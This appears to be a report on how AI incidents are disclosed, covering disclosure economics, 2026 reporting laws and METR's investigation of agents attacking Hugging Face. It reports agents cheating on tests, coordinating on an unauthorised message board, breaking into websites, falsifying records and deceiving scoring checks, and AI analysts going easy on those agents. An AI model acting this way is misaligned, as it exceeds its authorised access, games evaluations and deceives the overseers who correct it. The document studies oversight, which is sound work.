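China had no treaty duty to report SARS because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's member states adopted a new version in 2005, which took effect in 2007. A government must now assess an unusual health event within 48 hours, and notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as a doctor's message or a news story, and ask the government to verify them. This made it harder for a government to control what WHO knew. But the regulations contain no penalties, and a country that reports early can still expect other countries to restrict travel and trade.

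COVID-19 tested the new rules. On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan posted a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia, and WHO's staff in China found it online. WHO asked for verification the next day. China replied on 3 January, a day later than the rules allow. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease.

The events of the following weeks are still disputed. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it on 11 January, and that WHO officials complained privately about missing data while praising China in public. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Chinese government maintains that it informed WHO openly and promptly. An independent panel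 that WHO set up concluded in January 2021 that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020.

The official figures don't show whether Wuhan officials were hiding cases or couldn't find them. The count stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, which looks suspicious for a virus that was spreading fast, but doctors were also working with a narrow definition of a case and very few test kits.

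### Why companies can stay silent

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that voluntary disclosure should be enough. To apply it to AI, suppose everyone knows that every AI company has tested the safety of its model, and nobody can fake the results. The company with the best result publishes it. The others now look worse, so the best of them publishes too, and this continues until any company that stays silent must have the worst possible result.

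Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why the process can stop partway. Outsiders may not know whether a company has any evidence, and a company can't prove that it has none. Dye wrote about managers and investors, but his reasoning also applies to safety. Suppose a company's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company holds evidence of the true figure with probability p. It can publish any evidence it has or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants to appear as safe as possible to outsiders.

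Let t be the level of safety below which a company with evidence stays silent. At exactly t, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so t has to equal the average safety that outsiders expect of a silent company. Among all companies, a share 1 − p are silent because they have no evidence, and their average safety is 0.5. A further share, p × t, are silent because their evidence is bad, and their average safety is t/2. Setting the combined average equal to t gives

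t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If there is a 50% chance that a company has evidence about its safety, a company with evidence stays silent when its safety is below 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chance is 90%, it stays silent below 0.24.

| Chance that a company holds evidence | Stays silent below | Share of all companies hiding evidence | Share of silent companies hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
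| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Outsiders can't treat silence as proof of guilt, because when p is 0.5, 71% of silent companies have nothing to hide. When p is 0.9, an official who suspected every silent company would be right about two-thirds of the time. That accuracy might justify an inspection, but it wouldn't be a good basis for a fine.

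In the model, as testing gives more companies evidence, the share of all companies that hide something rises until p reaches 0.75, and at 0.9 it is still slightly higher than at 0.5. Testing greatly reduces concealment only when outsiders can be almost certain that a company has tested.

Dye's assumptions are generous in some respects. Real companies can word a report misleadingly, and they can influence p by deciding how hard to look. A company that never searches its records can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. Searching is also expensive. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI said in the autumn of 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for misbehaving agents.

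### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI began reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face, and in August it found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. The agent was researching medical spending during an internal test in June when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline using emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November.

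The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another 29 days to report it. Only the 29 days count as withholding, because the company apparently had nothing to report before it found the breach.

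Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

The Australian government was slow as well. Its security staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patient records,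 and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But a delay of 29 days would be too long in an emergency that leaves only days to act.

In another case, OpenAI knew what its agents had done and decided not to publish it. In the spring of 2026, the agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI later said it had kept silent because the episode didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described.

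Both reasons may be sincere, but the data was still selective. Ajeya Cotra was surprised to learn that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had set up message boards. An analyst who knew in June that OpenAI's agents had been filling an outside website with posts might have been less surprised.

OpenAI responded to the criticism with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September along with six reports of misbehaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety teams decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. It sets no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify outsiders. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack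 would have counted as complex, so the incidents most like an emergency have no deadline. The company also warned that its reports don't show how often models misbehave, which is the number a forecaster would most want.

Companies have sometimes disclosed incidents quickly. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. He credited new monitoring that triggers an alarm when a model in training misuses the internet. If he is right, faster detection helped as much as greater willingness to disclose.

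Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 is harder to classify as prompt or late. On 30 July the company said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported itself within two weeks of the first news of the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure was prompt if the company had only just found the breaches, but it came up to about three months after they happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* counts Anthropic among the companies that reported "months after the fact".

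Companies can also change the promises that forecasters rely on. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic concealed nothing, since it published the new policy, but forecasts of its behaviour based on the old one would have been wrong.

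Dropping a promise to pause may have mixed effects on disclosure. A company that has promised to pause when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one. Without the promise, its staff may report dangers more freely, but the reports are less likely to lead to a pause. Mengesha and colleagues note that such promises are also weak because developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

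### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require some of these reports. The table lists the main rules for developers of the most powerful models and the European Union's separate rule for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
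| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Generally 15 days | With the high-risk duties, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

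The later dates in the last row come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The law did not change the start date for the most powerful general-purpose models.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept firmer deadlines. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health within 15 days. OpenAI has signed the code, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* therefore disputes the company's claim that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour.

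California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that becomes real, a loss of control that causes injury or major damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The Medicare breach injured nobody and did little damage, so it would probably have counted only as an evasion of safeguards. The law limits that category to deception that points to a higher risk of catastrophe. If the breach had counted, OpenAI's 29 days would have been almost twice the time the law allows.

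None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under them, developers report to regulators in California, New York or Europe, and those regulators may have no duty to warn a victim on another continent. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting rules, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

The reports may be brief. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's reports will cover the same points, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That may be enough for an official to decide whom to contact, but it gives an analyst little to learn from. Companies also don't have to report how many tasks their agents completed without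 trouble.

Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that large developers must also send California a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and that they may not lie about such risks. Covering internal use is useful because the agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases were being tested inside OpenAI, and rules that cover only released products would not have applied to them.

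Outside forecasters will see little of this material, because the bill text that Sidley reproduces exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, and a published report could help an attacker. But confidentiality also means only officials can check forecasts against the full record. California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, which could start a public series, though it would grow slowly.

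Deadlines that run from discovery also do nothing to make a company search. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came in the eight weeks before discovery, which no such deadline would have shortened.

### Secrecy and rivalry between states

Governments have reasons for silence that companies lack, because a report of an AI incident could reveal a weakness in a country's defences or the progress of a secret programme. Dye's model includes no penalty for the act of publishing. Adding one equal to a tenth of the safety scale raises the level below which an informed party stays silent from 0.41 to 0.52 when p, the probability that a party is informed, is 0.5. Governments can also classify the evidence, which prevents outsiders from checking whether what they do publish is true.

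Rivalry makes even an honest report hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland between American and Chinese officials on the dangers of AI. According to people present, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

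The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both countries. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but gave no starting date. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one says "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

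These gaps are hard to fill. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would likely trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

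By mid-November the US and Chinese governments had made some progress with their AI dialogue, but their direct alert channel was unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He said the countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

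A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese agent broke into an American power company by accident, a quick call might persuade officials that it wasn't an attack. The channel would help less with forecasting, because each government would choose what to send and the other would have to decide whether to believe it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

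### Audits, whistleblowers and outside observers

Concealment often fails, and the public learned much of what it knows about AI incidents because someone outside the company noticed them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a shared software library, only after others had reported it.

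Outside testers are another source of information. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of their tests. On the same day, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face. They warned the company that it might have broken state and federal law, and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. Such a request makes destroying evidence riskier, even if it doesn't make any of the evidence public.

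Extending Dye's model shows when such scrutiny changes a company's behaviour. Suppose p is 0.5 and investigators have a 50% chance of exposing any evidence that a company hides. If exposure carries no penalty, the level below which companies stay silent rises slightly, from 0.41 to 0.45, because outsiders think better of a silent company that investigators haven't caught. If exposure carries a penalty worth a fifth of the safety scale, the level falls to 0.26, and 13% of all companies try to hide something, compared with 21% when there are no investigators. Audits therefore deter concealment only if being caught leaves a company worse off than disclosing the evidence would.

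Whistleblowers can reveal information that outsiders cannot see. Jiang's account of the Beijing hospital did more to correct the SARS figures than any formal report, and the government revised them within two weeks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the bill strengthens protection for employees who report violations of AI safety rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and lets them do so anonymously.

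But employees also need to know where to report their concerns. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some of the company's staff worry about national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues propose that a government agency regularly interview employees of the leading developers, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. An interviewer can ask about things that nobody has thought to report, and an employee who answers a routine question takes less risk than one who contacts a journalist.

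All these checks have gaps that matter in a fast emergency. Outsiders caught the agents on DSEwiki because the agents left traces on someone else's website, and they would have found nothing if the agents had stayed on OpenAI's computers. The researchers also published their findings months after the event. The Medicare agent left its traces on a government server, and the government still missed them. Auditors inside a company may see more, though usually on terms the company has agreed to, as when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

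Outside observation has also corrected governments. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Satellites can now photograph data centres as well, which limits how far a government can hide or exaggerate its computing power. But unlike a missile on a launch pad, an AI incident inside a military data centre might not be visible to a satellite.

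## Using AI to analyse an AI incident

A large AI incident can leave more text than a team of people could read in years, so investigators who obtain all of a company's records may need AI systems to do most of the reading. They would then be relying on the same kind of technology they are investigating. Weather services don't have this problem, because they study storms with instruments, such as barometers, that have nothing in common with a storm.

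An AI system may behave differently because someone is testing it, or it may tamper with the records. Either would make the data misleading before anyone analyses them. An AI used to analyse the incident may also share the faults of the system it is studying, so its conclusions may be wrong even if the data are sound.

### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

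| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester excludes the five tasks it cheated on.

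None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer that should have been hidden. Discarding the attempts would be fair only if the model cheated as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

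METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model appeared to cheat much less in tests, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of cheating attempts could therefore mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

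Viruses can escape tests too, because a mutation may alter the genetic material that a test looks for and cause laboratories to miss some cases. But they don't learn how laboratories identify positive cases and change their behaviour in response. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and two weeks later a large group of OpenAI's agents acted on what they had read in a scientific paper about their test.

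### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened in July when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the ExploitGym test, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, although they didn't intend any task to be impossible.

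OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. On 8 July one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scoring program would also check how they got the proof, so they spent days trying to use deception to pass a check that OpenAI had never included.

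The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

### The outside investigation

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

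Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders learn, so the terms of an investigation matter. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had reached, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the investigators couldn't examine activity outside the chosen period.

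OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had over 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. The investigators say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They couldn't run experiments on the main model in the attack, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

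The investigators got OpenAI to fill a large gap in the data. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators could find the agent responsible for only three of these. When OpenAI repeated the check with more messages, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

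OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board and shared another 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they could trace 99 to an agent in the enlarged set. With a sample of that size, the true share could be as low as about 95%, but coverage was still far better than before. Because some transcripts broke off early or had gaps, the investigators estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

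Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models process. Even if the average was only one million tokens, the set would contain about a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read them.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and nearly all the rest had run on the unreleased model.

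### What the AI analysts got wrong

METR states three limitations of relying on AI analysts. The analysts may have made errors that nobody caught, their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and the investigators had no reliable protection against an analyst that deliberately misled them.

The investigators caught errors serious enough to suggest that others probably went undiscovered. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search freely for anything interesting, many of its claims didn't hold up on closer inspection.

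About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. A general search for deception missed these entries, and the investigators found them only with a more specific search on their third visit. Even that search missed some known cases, including one involving the agent that founded the message board.

In the investigators' example of bias, an agent tried to insert malicious code into one of Hugging Face's private projects and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode didn't plainly call this deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both analysts had adopted the point of view of the agents they were supposed to be examining.

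The investigators misread the material too. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was part of an agent's name. Even so, they believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but they say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

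Some of their findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol more than others. If an AI analyst says that agents planned an attack and points to the message, a person can read it. A claim that something didn't happen is much harder to check. The investigators report that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, that none succeeded in deleting messages from the board, and that between three and six briefly considered alerting a human but didn't. These findings all rely on GPT-5.6 Sol having searched carefully and reported what it found, and an analyst that wanted to protect other agents could do so just by leaving things out.

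The investigators never noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying, and carelessness could explain every error they describe. But agents running on this model had knowingly helped others with forbidden activity, and the investigators worried that reading about this could lead the AI analysts to do the same.

### How much ten analysts are worth

Using more analysts can help investigators because one may notice what another overlooks. But as with ensembles of forecasts, it helps less when the analysts' errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together.

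Suppose there are k analysts whose errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)r) / k times the variance of a single analyst's error. With n independent analysts it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent analysts that the group is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Ten analysts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never bring the effective number above 1/r, which here is two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this ceiling to panels of AI judges. The formula can still overstate the group's value, because it covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every analyst is too charitable to AI agents by the same amount, their average will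 be off by that amount too, however many analysts there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer). The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model was wrong if it disagreed with most of them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

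A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But pairs that people found difficult explain only 7% to 14% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and that of independent voters, depending on how finely Kohli grades difficulty.

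*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, investigators who switch to more accurate models will get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones will be common to several models.

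In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can share wrong answers even when they are confident, but it included only 12 questions that both got wrong, and the result was not statistically significant.

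Running one model many times adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most extreme model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent from 1.116 independent ratings to 1.123. Nearly all the analysts in the Hugging Face investigation were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were closer to one model run many times than to a panel of different models.

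Nobody has measured these correlations for the analysis of AI incidents, where they could be higher or lower. An average correlation could also be misleading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* distinguishes judges that fail together on everything from judges that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases. AI analysts might make unrelated mistakes about dates and message counts but all miss the same kind of deception.

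### Models that favour their own work

An analyst that favours the system under study is worse than a careless one, because its errors are all in the same direction. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this favouritism in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, using 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing which model had written them.

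A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most, by 2.94 places out of a possible seven. Asking for an overall ranking without set criteria made little difference, and revealing the models' names reduced the average only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the questions used for that comparison.

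Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers too high or the other models ranked them too low. The effect also varies by task. When the models judged simulated consultations with patients, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by only 0.89 places.

Favouritism can extend to related models. In the same experiment, models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, though this figure includes each model's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI judges also favoured models that behaved like them. This matters for the Hugging Face investigation because OpenAI had built both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model that made up most of the attackers.

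Researchers still disagree about what causes the favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was stronger when a model identified an answer as its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story rules that they or other models had picked from a shared list. The favouritism disappeared when the judges weren't told which model had picked a set. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, even when the label was false.

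Much of the favouritism in blind tests may therefore be a preference for a familiar style. That would still be a problem for investigators, because agents' transcripts are full of their style of reasoning. But none of these experiments asked a model to judge misconduct, and a model that prefers its own medical answers won't necessarily excuse an agent that steals passwords. The investigators' observation that GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the attackers' point of view is more direct evidence, though it comes from a few examples and no other model analysed the same transcripts.

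### Why AI works better for weather

Weather services also use AI, but they worry less about its errors because they can soon check forecasts against the actual weather. AI weather models learn patterns from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting the Future* that this became possible because governments had spent decades collecting and sharing observations, which weather centres used to build consistent reconstructions of past weather.

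Weather models trained on the same reconstructions of past weather may well share errors, but a ten-day forecast can be checked against observations ten days later. From July to September 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored forecasts from its AI system and its physics-based model side by side, using temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above the ground across much of the northern hemisphere. If both models had been too warm over Spain, thermometer readings there would have revealed the error, however closely the models agreed.

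Jean and colleagues still see open questions, such as whether an AI model that works well in one region will work in another. They also expect human experts to keep checking warnings that lives depend on. Investigating an AI incident is harder, because no later measurement will show why an agent joined the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators can only compare different readings of the transcripts.

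AI systems that forecast events such as elections or price changes are easier to check than AI analysts, because the events either happen or don't. Researchers can give people and AI systems the same questions and compare their scores. To be fair, the questions have to concern events after the AI system's training ended, because otherwise the answers may be in its training data. But even if a system beat the superforecasters on such questions, officials would have the same doubts about its estimate of a 1% risk as about the superforecasters' estimates. They also couldn't judge from its score whether to trust its account of what a group of agents was trying to do.

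### Checking an AI analyst

Investigators could use a model from a different company so that GPT-5.6 Sol would not be examining other copies of itself. This would probably reduce favouritism, but it would do less about shared errors, because most of the overlap in errors also exists between models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than other pairs on one set of questions, and about seven points more often on another.

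A developer may also refuse to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts. A model's safeguards against cyberattacks can stop it from analysing one. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI provided a version without those safeguards, and a rival company might not do the same.

Several models would be more useful for finding disagreements than for voting. In the test on Colombian law, at least one model nearly always gave the right answer, but the vote often missed it. People could therefore read the passages on which AI analysts disagree. They would also need to read some on which the analysts agree, since Kohli's nine models sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

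Random sampling by people is the most independent check, but it is slow and can miss rare behaviour. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. If people read 30 of the 1,300 transcripts, which would take 1,500 hours, and found no attempt to deceive humans, about 120 of the transcripts could still contain such attempts. If only three transcripts contained them, people would have to read about 820 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. Reading short random passages is quicker, but the investigators found them hard to understand without the surrounding text.

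Sampling works much better for simple questions. A sample of 100 messages was enough to show that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. AI analysts searched for matches, but a person could easily confirm each one by comparing the message with the transcript.

Investigators can also test an AI analyst on cases where they already know the answer. They might mix in 50 transcripts in which people have confirmed an attempt to deceive. If the analyst finds 45 of these, it misses about 10%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 3% to 22%. The investigators could then correct their counts for the cases it probably missed.

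METR did something similar for the times of events. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so AI analysts helped reconstruct the times from clues. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found the reconstructed times were accurate to within a few minutes.

Good test cases for deception are harder to prepare because they have to resemble deception that investigators haven't yet found. An analyst that wanted to mislead investigators might also recognise the planted cases and report those honestly. This is a real possibility with a model that reasons about its test environment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in June. Planted cases therefore test for carelessness better than they test for dishonesty.

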